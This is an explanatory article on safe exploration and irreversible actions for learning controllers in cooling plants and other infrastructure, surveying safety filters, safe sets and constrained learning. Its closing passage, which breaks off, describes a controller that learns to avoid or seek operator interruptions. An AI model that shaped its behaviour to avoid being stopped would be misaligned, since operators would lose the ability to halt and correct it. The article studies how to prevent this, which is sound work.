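# Irreversible actions and safe exploration when AI controls physical infrastructure

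## How plants are controlled and which actions cannot be undone

A learning controller is a control program whose decisions come from a model or policy fitted to data. Learning controllers now set temperatures, flows and equipment schedules in data centers, commercial buildings and some industrial plants, and researchers are studying them for power grids. Their main appeal is saving energy. A large cooling plant has far more combinations of settings than an engineer can tune by hand, and a program that learns from operating data can find combinations that use less energy. But the program learns partly by trying actions, and some actions can do damage that it cannot undo, such as burning out a motor that someone must then replace. Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions in order to learn while staying in recoverable states, which are those from which some available controller can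 still keep the plant within its limits.

### The layers of control in a chilled-water plant

Much of the practical experience comes from chilled-water plants, which cool large buildings and campuses. Chillers, which are big refrigeration machines, cool a loop of water. Pumps push that water through coils in the building's air ducts, where it picks up heat before returning to the chillers. A second loop carries the heat from the chillers to cooling towers, which release it outdoors.

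At the lowest level, each piece of equipment has its own controller, which holds one measurement at a target value, the setpoint, by moving one device such as a valve or a fan. Most of these controllers use some form of proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, give a formula that amounts to a sum of three terms:

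$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the gap between setpoint and reading, $u$ is the command to the device, and a technician tunes the constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$. The first term reacts to the present gap. Used alone, it leaves a residual error. In the review's simulated room, a 3 K drop in outdoor temperature left the room about 0.33 K off target. The integral term accumulates the gap over time and removes this error. The derivative term reacts to the gap's rate of change, and technicians usually leave it out because buildings respond slowly. The integral term can also cause overshoot because it retains past error. When the same team simulated a loop that stayed active through an eight-hour night shutdown, the accumulated error held the heating valve fully open after restart, and the room rose more than 6 K above its target.

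Supervisory control sits above these loops, choosing the setpoints and deciding which machines run. *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives the chilled-water setpoint a lower and an upper limit. Water that is too cold can freeze inside the chiller's evaporator, where the refrigerant takes up heat, and water that is too warm no longer dries the air. In most plants this layer is a fixed set of rules. Under an addendum to ASHRAE's guideline on standard control sequences (ASHRAE, 2021), the plant starts another chiller when the supply water has stayed 2 °F above its setpoint for 15 minutes, and keeps every combination of chillers running for at least 15 minutes. When one chiller replaces another, the plant starts the new one and checks that it runs properly for five minutes before stopping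 the old one, so that no cooling capacity is lost if the new one fails.

Human operators watch the alarms, override the rules, take machines out of service and decide whether a learning controller has any authority. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran at two commercial sites. The system's recommendations had no effect until an operator flipped a switch.

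Interlocks stand apart from all of this: independent hardware or logic that forces equipment to a safe condition whatever the controller commands. A chiller manual reproduced on ManualsOnline lists limits of 185 °F (85 °C) for the bearings and 33 °F (0.6 °C) for the refrigerant in a water chiller's evaporator. For excessive condenser pressure it lists two protections, one in the machine's controls and one in a separate switch, at nearly the same pressure. A Carrier manual has the chiller shut down once a flow switch has signaled lost water flow for more than three seconds. The controller that Luo and colleagues describe issued commands every five minutes, so no supervisory program on that schedule could do the flow switch's job, however good its model. (Safety standards grade such protective functions by reliability, in what they term safety integrity levels.)

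An interlock has a narrow purpose, though. Stopping a chiller saves the compressor and deprives the building, or the servers, of that chiller's cooling.

### Where a learning controller attaches, and how it chooses

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four ways to use a learning program in a control system. It can tune the constants of an existing PID loop, replace the loop and drive the valve itself, work jointly with a model-based optimizer, or write setpoints and schedules for lower-level controllers. Luo and colleagues' system does the last of these, which leaves the equipment controllers and interlocks in place.

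Their method was reinforcement learning, a family of techniques for improving a policy by trial and error. A policy is a rule that maps the plant's current state to an action. After each action the program receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and it adjusts the policy to raise the total of future rewards. At the commercial sites the state was a list of 50 sensor readings and equipment statuses, the action was a list of 12 setpoints and on/off choices, and the reward was the plant's energy use over five minutes with a minus sign in front. To learn whether an unfamiliar action is better, the program must sometimes take it, and that is exploration. In outline, the problem was

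$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le a_t \le y, \qquad c(\text{future readings}) \le u$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward and $\gamma$ a factor of at most 1 that can discount later rewards. The bounds on the action $a_t$ are action constraints, for example a chiller setpoint between 40 and 52 °F, and software can check them before it sends the command. The last inequality is an observation constraint, a limit on a future sensor reading. Software can only predict whether the plant will meet it.

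Model-predictive control approaches the same problem with an explicit model of the plant. At each step it computes the best sequence of actions over a coming period, carries out the first action, then measures and plans again. The ASHRAE handbook chapter describes an ice-storage controller that plans over 24 hours and replans about every half hour. *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning instead does most of its computing during training, after which the finished policy can be evaluated very quickly. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) adds that model-predictive control suits settings where data are scarce and can guarantee that the plant respects its limits, while reinforcement learning needs plentiful data and has difficulty with safety. The guarantee holds for the real plant only as far as the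 model is right. Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because it spared them building and maintaining a detailed physical model of every site. Their program still borrows from model-predictive control, predicting the consequences of many candidate actions at each step and discarding those predicted to break a limit.

The potential gain from optimizing a plant's settings varies a good deal. According to *Large Commercial Buildings*, training material from the US national laboratory PNNL, warmer chilled water improves chiller efficiency by about 2% per degree. An optimizer rewarded for saving energy therefore has a reason to run the water as warm as the constraints permit, so the constraints must provide the protection that an engineer's comfortable margin used to provide. Warmer water does not always save energy, however. In one of the simulated plants in *When does deep reinforcement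 learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), it needed so much more pumping that the best setpoint fell from about 7.75 °C at low load to 5.6 °C at high load. In another, a learning program chose the condenser water temperature and the number of chillers. It arrived at roughly the rule that engineers already use, and had only 1.3% to gain over a well-tuned version of that rule, which is too little to justify even a small risk of breaking a chiller.

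### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible if no available action can restore the plant afterwards within a stated time and at a stated cost. The classification therefore depends on the available actions, the time limit and the cost limit. A control program that can only write setpoints cannot recover a chiller with a ruined motor, but an owner with a repair contract, a budget and two months to wait can pay for an expensive repair.

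Whether a mistake can be undone depends partly on the actions available afterwards. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) had a simulated robot arm learn to move objects on a table without any outside reset. As they moved the goals closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object irretrievably on the floor rose from 10% to 95%. When they added a shelf below the edge, objects left the table just as often, but no run ended in a permanent loss because the arm could reach the shelf. A person can also make recovery possible. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a robot that enters an irreversible state cannot leave such states until a human resets the scene. In a cooling plant, a spare chiller or a tank of cold water similarly helps make recovery possible.

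The clearest irreversible actions are those that permanently damage equipment. Servers that overheat can fail outright, and a compressor that loses oil pressure can seize. Some safety limits are moderate. Guo and Barooah (2025), in *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers*, note that water returning from a chiller's condenser is normally around 35 °C and should stay below 48.9 °C to protect pipes and cooling towers.

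Wear is harder to see because no single action causes the failure. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues explain that a narrower temperature band in an ordinary thermostat reduces temperature swings but increases switching, and that excessive cycling in boilers leads to premature burner failure. Each start shortens the machine's life a little, and no later command can reverse that. A reward that counts only energy does not account for this wear unless engineers add a penalty or limit the number of starts.

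Other actions cannot be reversed for a while. After certain faults, a chiller covered by a manual on ManualsHive restarts only when a built-in timer allows it, and the commercial sites had a rule against switching chillers on and off more than once every two hours. Whether stopping a chiller under such a rule counts as irreversible depends on the time available. The delay matters little over a day, but if the afternoon load will exceed the remaining capacity in forty minutes, the chiller cannot be restarted in time.

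In a cascade, one event sets off the next. When a power line trips, its current moves to neighboring lines. If two parallel lines each carry 60% of their rated load and one trips, the other must carry 120% and may trip as well. A milder cascade can occur in the many cooling plants that have separate pumps for the chillers' loop and the building's loop. ASHRAE warns in its 2021 addendum that when the building's pumps draw more water than the chillers' pumps supply, warm return water mixes into the supply and raises its temperature. The building then draws still more water, and the load on the chillers falls even as the building gets warmer. To stop this cycle, the standard rules call for starting another chiller once the building's supply water has been more than 2 °F warmer than the chillers' for ten minutes with the chillers' pumps at full speed.

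The plant in that sequence gets into trouble because nobody adds a chiller, even if no one gives a bad command, so holding the last setpoint can do as much harm as changing it. Suppose that a server room loses its cooling and warms by 1 °C a minute, that the servers fail after a rise of 12 °C, and that a standby chiller needs eight minutes to deliver cold water. Whoever is in charge has four minutes to start the chiller. After that the servers will fail, although the room is still 8 °C below the point of failure and no sensor has crossed its limit. A controller that decides every five minutes, beginning when the cooling is lost, can start the chiller in time only at its first decision. Switching the controller off does not stop the room from warming.

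### Why ordinary trial and error fits badly

Reinforcement learning became known through games and simulators, where a program can fail and restart a million times. A site has only one plant, which runs in real time, so data comes in slowly. Luo and colleagues collected a sample every five minutes, or around 300 a day, and the building's managers expected the program to match the existing rules within weeks.

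Old records are less useful than their volume suggests. The rule-based controller at those sites had repeatedly taken the same actions, so neural networks trained on its history often predicted from the state alone, without using the action. The records are also likely to lack the most dangerous states, since operators, rules and interlocks are meant to keep the plant out of them.

A simulator can supply the missing states if its physics holds there. Guo and Barooah tested a widely used chiller model by cutting the flow of condenser water to a tenth of its normal value. The model predicted water leaving the machine at 90 °C, which no real chiller would produce, because it didn't limit how much heat the condenser can transfer. Engineers who stay within the normal range never encounter this error, but a reinforcement learner does because it finds the plant's limits by crossing them and receiving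 poor rewards. Guo and Barooah built a model that caps the heat transfer, so that a bad command produces a plausible failure.

Small risks accumulate over repeated decisions. If each decision has a probability $\varepsilon$ of causing an irreversible failure, the chance of avoiding one over $t$ decisions is $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Shaik and Venkataraman use the general form of this product to show that a learner without resets becomes trapped with probability approaching 1 whenever the risk per step stays above some fixed positive level. Exploration therefore has to become safer over time or stop. A plant that makes one decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year. At a one-in-a-million risk per decision, the chance of an irreversible failure is roughly 10% over one year and 65% over ten.

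### What different kinds of evidence can show about rare harm

A mathematical proof can cover every case its assumptions allow, including failures nobody has seen, but it may not hold if those assumptions don't match the machinery. Simulation can repeat a disaster thousands of times to estimate how often a safeguard catches it, but the estimate may be wrong if the model is inaccurate, as the chiller model at 90 °C illustrates. Most published work relies on simulation. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had been implemented in a real building.

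Live trials test a controller under real physical conditions, but they are too short to measure the rate of rare failures well. A controller that caused one serious failure a year on average would still get through a 90-day trial without incident about 78% of the time. Ninety days without a failure are only enough to reject, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above roughly one a month. Trials are much better at measuring energy savings, which accrue every hour. Several years of routine operation can give a much tighter bound on the failure rate if the operator publishes the hours run and the failures along with the savings, but companies have little reason to volunteer the failures. Accident investigations establish how a rare failure unfolded, often in detail, but seldom how many similar plants ran without one.

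Because serious harm is rare, lesser events can provide more statistical information, such as interlock trips, takeovers by the conventional controller, and readings that exceed their limits. They happen often enough to count within a few months. These events predict accidents only to the extent that the two share causes, which is more plausible for gradual overheating than for a fault that no sensor registers.

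## Theory: learning without entering a state from which there is no return

Consider an invented controller for a cooling plant. It makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and 5% of the time it tries an unfamiliar action in order to learn. Each exploratory action has a 0.1% chance of causing permanent damage, whatever happened before. Over 90 days,

$$90 \times 288 \times 0.05 = 1{,}296 \text{ exploratory actions}, \qquad 1 - 0.999^{1296} \approx 0.73$$

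so the plant has about a 73% chance of permanent damage before the trial ends. Exploring a tenth as often would cut that to 12%, but the program would also learn more slowly. To reach 1% without exploring less, the engineers would have to reduce the risk of each exploratory action to about 1 in 129,000. Confirming such a low risk with 95% confidence would take some 386,000 exploratory actions without damage, or 73 years at 14.4 a day.

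In the example, every exploratory action is equally dangerous. In a real plant, most of the danger comes from particular actions under particular conditions, and someone who knows roughly which ones can let the program explore the rest. Much of the theory of safe exploration is about how much that person has to know.

### Why some knowledge has to come first

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing tells them apart beforehand. Any rule for choosing must pick one of the two with probability at least one half, so if that action is the bad one, the learner gets low reward forever at least half the time. A better algorithm can't prevent this,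 because the learner can only distinguish the actions by taking one, and the result is permanent. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that losses are bounded, that someone resets the system, or that every state can be reached from every other.

Letting the learner decline to act helps only in part. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that at each step either commits to its usual policy, which can gain at most 1 but lose any amount, or abstains and receives 0. They assume that the result of committing changes only gradually as conditions become less familiar. Even so, a learner that commits at the first step whatever the conditions can have an infinite expected loss, if extremely unfamiliar conditions are common enough. No algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks toward zero when all the conditions it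 meets are far from familiar. Abstaining reveals nothing about what committing would have done, so a learner that always abstains is safe but never improves. In a plant, abstaining would usually have to mean handing control to the conventional fallback controller rather than holding the last setpoints.

Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner ask a mentor, who shows it what to do when conditions look unlike anything it has experienced. They prove that the learner's average shortfall from the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero over time. The proof relies on a measure of how similar two states are, and the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions $n$ in that measure grows. The bound on the total shortfall over $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With one dimension, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps.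 With 50, the number of readings at the two commercial cooling sites, it takes $2^{102}$ times as many, or about $5 \times 10^{30}$. Readings in a cooling plant are correlated, so the effective number of dimensions is probably much smaller, but someone would have to establish that for the specific plant.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) and *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) classify methods partly by what engineers must supply in advance. The comparison of the main approaches below uses the same criterion.

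| Approach | What engineers must supply | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Backup policy with a learned safety function | A safe starting state and a controller that leads back from trouble | Every action, if the learned function is accurate |
| Ability to return | Probabilities for the different ways the plant might behave | Getting back to a home state with a chosen probability |
| Growing a safe set | Some settings known to be safe, and a limit on how abruptly safety can change | Every trial, with a chosen probability |
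| Limit on expected cost | A cost for unsafe events; for safe learning, also a rough model and a safe initial policy | The average cost |
| Safety filter | A model of how actions affect the limits, or a set of recoverable states | Each action, if the model is right and an acceptable action exists |
| Asking for help | A competent mentor and a measure of similarity | Performance close to the mentor's |

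### Safety as the ability to return

Researchers at Siemens and partner universities studied this problem for industrial plants, with a gas turbine in mind. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) define a fatal transition as one whose reward falls below a set threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. A state is critical if some policy can guarantee this, but at least one available action could be fatal or lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

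Their simulated turbine shows why current readings can mislead. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the machine. Fuel $f$ runs from 0 to 1 and can change by only 0.05 per step. The humming $h$ then follows

$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\; f_{t+1}/5\right)$$

so strong humming keeps growing whenever $f$ is above 0.5. Take a turbine at $f = 0.9$ and $h = 5$. By the simulator's formula its reward is about 2.3, nearly twice the 1.166 that the best policy averages. Yet if the controller cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming still rises to $2 \times 0.85 \times 5 = 8.5$ and then to $2 \times 0.80 \times 8.5 = 13.6$. The reward drops to about −4.7, far below the fatal threshold of −1. The turbine was already beyond saving while it was performing well.

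Hans and colleagues use two components to keep a learner out of such states. A backup policy, which can be the plant's existing controller, takes over when the learner reaches an unknown state and leads it back to familiar ones. A safety function estimates the worst reward that would follow if the learner took a given action and then handed over to the backup policy. The learner tries only actions that this function rates as safe, and works outward gradually from its starting state. In simulation it explored most of the safely reachable states without a fatal transition, and one learning method then found the optimal policy from the data. A second version, which learned its backup policy from just 324 recorded steps, also stayed safe but rejected actions too early and explored less. The paper leaves open how to bound the error of the safety function, which is learned from data and must be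 accurate for untried actions.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, put this uncertainty into the definition of safety. The learner holds a belief, a probability distribution over the ways the world might work. Someone may recall it at a random time $T$. An exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr\left(\text{reach the home state } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r\right) \ge \delta$$

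where $S_T$ is the state at recall and the probability takes in both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about the world. A single return policy has to serve for all the possible worlds together. A learner may be certain that one of two routes leads home without knowing which, and then it cannot count on getting back.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of forbidden states and actions is not always enough. An action such as starting a chiller can be harmless once but ruinous when repeated, though a list can handle this if the state includes a count of past starts. Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so Moldovan and Abbeel impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly.

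They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that could descend steep slopes but not climb them. Under an ordinary exploration algorithm, the rover soon drove into a crater and got stuck. With $\delta = 0.98$ it learned more than twice as much about the terrain, measured by reduced uncertainty, and with $\delta = 0.70$ about eleven times as much. Safety and learning go together up to a point, because a stuck rover learns nothing more. But a 2% chance of never returning, which may be tolerable for a rover, would be too high for most cooling plants. Operators would also need a deadline for returning, which the method allows as an option, and a definition of home that includes the condition of the equipment, since a chiller can return to its normal temperature with a worn-out bearing.

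Being able to return also doesn't prevent harm along the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), which again used a simulated rover, required every state the rover visited to be safe and to have a safe way back. The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. When the method checked only whether states were safe, the rover quickly reached a place with no safe path onward.

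### Growing a known safe set

When engineers know some safe settings but have no full model of the plant, the learner can start from those settings and expand outward. SafeOpt, published in 2015, is the standard algorithm of this kind. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out its logic and test how well it holds up. Let $f(x)$ be some measure of safety at setting $x$, which must stay at or above a threshold $h$. After $t$ trials the algorithm has a lower confidence bound $\ell_t(x)$ on that measure. It also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance $d$ between settings. The new safe set is

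$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \left\{ x' : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \right\}$$

Suppose that cooling water at 7 °C keeps a server room at least 3 °C below its temperature limit, and that this margin shrinks by at most 1.5 °C for each degree the water warms. Every setting up to 9 °C is then safe to try. If a trial at 9 °C shows a margin of at least 1.5 °C, the safe set grows to include 10 °C. But if the margin can shrink by 3 °C per degree, the trial at 9 °C could put the room 3 °C over its limit.

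SafeOpt derives the lower bound $\ell_t$ from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts $f$ at each setting with a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The proof also requires the true curve to stay within the range $\mu_t \pm \beta_t \sigma_t$ at every setting and after every trial. To ensure this, the standard formulas set $\beta_t$ to an upper bound on the norm of $f$, which measures how irregular the curve is, plus a term for noise. But nobody knows the norm of a curve they have yet to measure, and Fiedler and colleagues reported that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, typically setting $\beta_t$ to 2, 3 or 4.

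They measured the consequences on artificial curves with a norm of 10, for which the standard formulas would make $\beta_t$ more than 10. With $\beta_t = 2$, the true curve left the range that was supposed to contain it in about 27% of tests on average. When they ran the whole algorithm 10,000 times on one such curve, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. They propose a variant that doesn't need the norm and whose safety depends on the Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. An engineer can at least reason about the Lipschitz constant, for example by considering how sharply a temperature responds to a setpoint. But estimating it from data would require trials, which would themselves have to be safe.

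Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) points out that reasonable prior knowledge does not, in general, give an upper limit on the norm. The norm computed directly from data is a lower limit, so relying on it understates the risk. The paper proposes estimating the norm from how quickly the prediction error shrinks as data accumulate. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes the assumptions about noise but still takes the norm as known, and *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) needs a known limit on it. A review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), adds that the rigorous bounds are often too conservative and that rules of thumb can still produce usefully cautious behavior. This is a fair defense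 of using rules of thumb on a robot that can survive a fall, but a much weaker one for a chiller.

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) also notes that SafeOpt may never reach the best setting if unsafe settings separate it from the starting set. SafeOpt treats each trial as a separate experiment with one result, which suits tuning a PID loop better than making a sequence of decisions in which each one changes the plant for the next.

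For data-center cooling, *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) suggests getting the starting set by running the fans and water flow very high, which is expensive but generally keeps the air cold enough. The learner can then explore around this known safe action, similar to the limited random walk in a later data-center trial. The safe action brings the plant back from routine excursions, but not from a major equipment failure.

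Hammar and colleagues' program infers a starting set of safe settings from monitoring data collected during ordinary operation, then expands the set through small trials. They tested it on a 5G mobile network testbed, where the settings include how much processor capacity each component receives. They gave the program a diagram of which variables influence which, with 220 variables and 367 links, and it needed up to ten times less data than methods that ignore the diagram. Engineers who have the drawings of a cooling plant could supply similar knowledge. But the testbed provides little evidence about permanent damage, because a bad setting there mostly means slow service until someone changes it back.

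### Limits on average cost and limits at every step

Much of the literature treats safety as a budget. Its starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for undesirable events, and the learner solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

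where $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $d$ the budget.

An example with two states shows what such a budget permits. A plant is either working or ruined, and each day the controller chooses between two policies. The cautious policy earns 1 and never ruins the plant. The bold policy earns 2 but has a 1% chance of ruining it. Ruin has a cost of 1, and the budget is $d = 0.01$ per day. The bold policy's expected cost is $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$, which is within the budget, and it earns more, so the optimal choice is the bold policy every day. After 100 days, the plant has only a 37% chance of still working. A limit that holds at every step, such as "never enter the ruined state", would rule out the bold policy. The formulation looks harmless on paper because each episode usually starts afresh, with the plant working again even if it was ruined in the previous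 episode.

The optimal policy can also be random. A controller with half the budget could act boldly on half the days, chosen by coin toss. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) lists this randomness as a complication of the approach and adds that the constraints may hold for only some states.

Many algorithms for constrained problems meet the budget only once learning has finished. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode of learning. Their program draws many plausible models of the plant and accepts a policy only if it meets a tightened limit in all of them. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the real plant. For a plant with 50 readings, however, their formula requires more than 200 billion models, even with a norm limit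 of 1 and 95% confidence. They describe the formula as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models gave safe policies in practice, including on real robots. This result is encouraging, but the proof does not apply with fewer models than the formula requires.

The guarantee also limits only expected cost. Setting the budget to zero would make it a limit at every step, because costs are never negative and so can average zero only if they never occur. But the proof assumes an initial policy whose expected cost is below the budget by some margin, and no policy can have an expected cost below zero. The theorem therefore cannot cover a budget of zero, which is the case that matters most for irreversible damage.

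Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, raise another objection to expected cost. It does not show whether the current state will lead to a violation, and it gives the learner less to learn from as violations become rarer. They train a function to estimate which states are not only within limits now but will stay within limits indefinitely under the current policy. In a simulated emergency-braking task, their policy stayed within limits in every state tested. On four harder control problems, violations were low but not zero.

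### Filters that check each action

A safety filter stands between the learning controller and the plant and blocks or alters proposed actions. It can work with almost any learning method. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, developed a simple one with data-center cooling as a motivating case. From recorded data they train a model of how an action changes each safety reading over one step,

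$$c(s,a) \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

where $\bar c(s)$ is the current reading and $g(s)$ its sensitivity to each part of the action. If the predicted reading exceeds its limit $C$, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that brings it back:

$$a^* = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose the air is at 24 °C with a limit of 25 °C, and the learner proposes to reduce both the fan speed and the water flow by one unit. If those reductions warm the air by 1 °C and 0.5 °C per unit, the predicted temperature is 25.5 °C. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4$, so the filter permits reductions of 0.6 units in fan speed and 0.8 units in water flow, which bring the predicted temperature to 25 °C.

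Dalal and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks that involved steering a ball or a spaceship within boundaries, and counted no violations in ten runs of each. The count excludes any violations while collecting data for the model. That data came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending at a time limit or when the object crossed a boundary. They explain that on a real plant, a conservative controller would take over at a limit set well inside the dangerous one. The simple formula also assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time and that a correction over one or a few steps is enough.

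The last assumption fails in the server room described earlier, where the standby chiller has to start within four minutes of the loss of cooling. A filter that looks one five-minute step ahead predicts a rise of 5 °C at the first decision and 10 °C at the second, both below the 12 °C at which the servers fail. It first predicts a violation at minute 10, six minutes too late for the chiller to help. With a tighter limit, the filter would predict a violation sooner, but its model would still show no benefit from starting the chiller, because no cold water arrives within five minutes.

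Control barrier functions deal with gradual approach to a limit. Engineers choose a function $b(x)$ that is positive inside the permitted region, such as the number of degrees left before the limit, and require

$$b(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(x_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, a margin of 4 °C may shrink to no less than 3 °C in one step, then to 2.25 °C, so the margin must shrink more slowly as the plant nears the limit. At each step the filter selects the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If the margin will fall by 2 °C even with every machine at full power, no permitted action exists. In experiments with a barrier function learned from data, *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the violations during training to this situation. A filter therefore also needs a rule for when no action is permitted, which in a plant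 usually means switching to a fallback controller or triggering an interlock. The paper adds that if the chosen type of model cannot represent the real system, the guarantee applies to the best approximation of it.

To ensure that an acceptable action always exists, the filter has to keep the plant inside a controlled invariant set. From every state in such a set, at least one action keeps the plant in the set. An engineer who has a model of the plant can compute one by starting with all the states that are within limits, removing those from which every action leads outside the set, and repeating until there are none left to remove. In the server room with its cooling lost and the standby chiller off, this removes every state in which the room has already warmed by more than 4 °C. A filter that permits only actions leading to the remaining states is often called a shield. The ensemble filter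 at the two commercial cooling sites, which compared the predictions of several models, worked similarly but more approximately.

Hashimoto and colleagues build such a set from data when the plant's behavior is random and unknown. They aim for a set in which some policy keeps the plant for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. This guarantee weakens over time. If $N$ is one day and $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the chance of leaving the set over 90 days could be as high as $1 - 0.999^{90}$, or 8.6%. That is much lower than 73%, but still high for the loss of a chiller. Their proof also requires independently collected data for each stage of the calculation. A working shield would reuse its data and update as it runs, and they say the proof does not extend to that procedure without further argument.

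### Learned estimates of reversibility and penalties for lost options

A learner could also estimate directly whether it can undo an action, for example from the order of events in recorded data. If a pump often goes from on to off and back again, stopping it is probably reversible. If a bearing goes from smooth to rough but never back, that change is probably irreversible. Plant records again contain few dangerous states, which are the ones the learner most needs to recognize. They also contain no evidence about whether an action that nobody has tried can be undone.

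*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) ran into a similar problem in simulation. Its method first trained a safety policy to avoid mistakes, then relied on that policy while the learner practiced reaching new goals. This largely worked, and accounting for the distance to failure was crucial. Most of the remaining failures occurred in regions of the state space where the safety policy had received too little training. One proposed remedy is to train several estimators and treat disagreement among them as a warning, but this misses unfamiliar conditions when the estimators all make the same mistake.

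A penalty for lost options avoids having to label each action as reversible or irreversible. The learner receives its usual reward minus a charge for every state it can no longer reach:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\left[R(s_{\text{base}}) - R(s')\right]$$

Here $R$ is the share of relevant states that remain reachable, $s'$ is the state after the action, and $s_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline for comparison. This approach is attractive because nobody has to list every possible kind of damage. A ruined compressor makes many future states unreachable, whatever ruined it.

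In a plant, the choice of baseline strongly affects what the controller is penalized for. If $s_{\text{base}}$ is the state that would have followed from doing nothing, a controller that ignores the failing server room receives no penalty, because the servers are also destroyed in the baseline. If $s_{\text{base}}$ is the starting state, the controller is penalized for losses it didn't cause, such as a pump that fails by itself, and may resist ordinary changes that the operators want.

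A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty. With $\lambda = 20$, an action that removes 10% of the reachable states incurs a penalty of 2 units, so the learner will take it to gain 3 units of reward from energy savings. Dalal and colleagues saw a related weakness when they used penalties alone to keep their simulated objects away from boundaries. They tested six widths for the penalized zone, and a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every width.

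## Theory: interrupting a learning controller and handing control back

The safeguards described so far limit what a learning controller does while it is in charge. Operators also need to be able to stop it and hand control to something else. A stop can change how the controller behaves afterwards, because the controller keeps learning from data that now include the stop.

### How a stop can bias learning

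*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is more important. It rains half the time, and when the robot gets rained on, someone shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Working outside then earns no more than 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out. A cooling controller could acquire a similar bias if operators often happened to take over for maintenance while it was running the water warm. It could also learn to seek interruptions if the fallback controller earned more reward than it did in some conditions.

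Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by treating a stop as a temporary change in the learner's own policy instead of an event in its surroundings. At step $t$ the system follows

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a\mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

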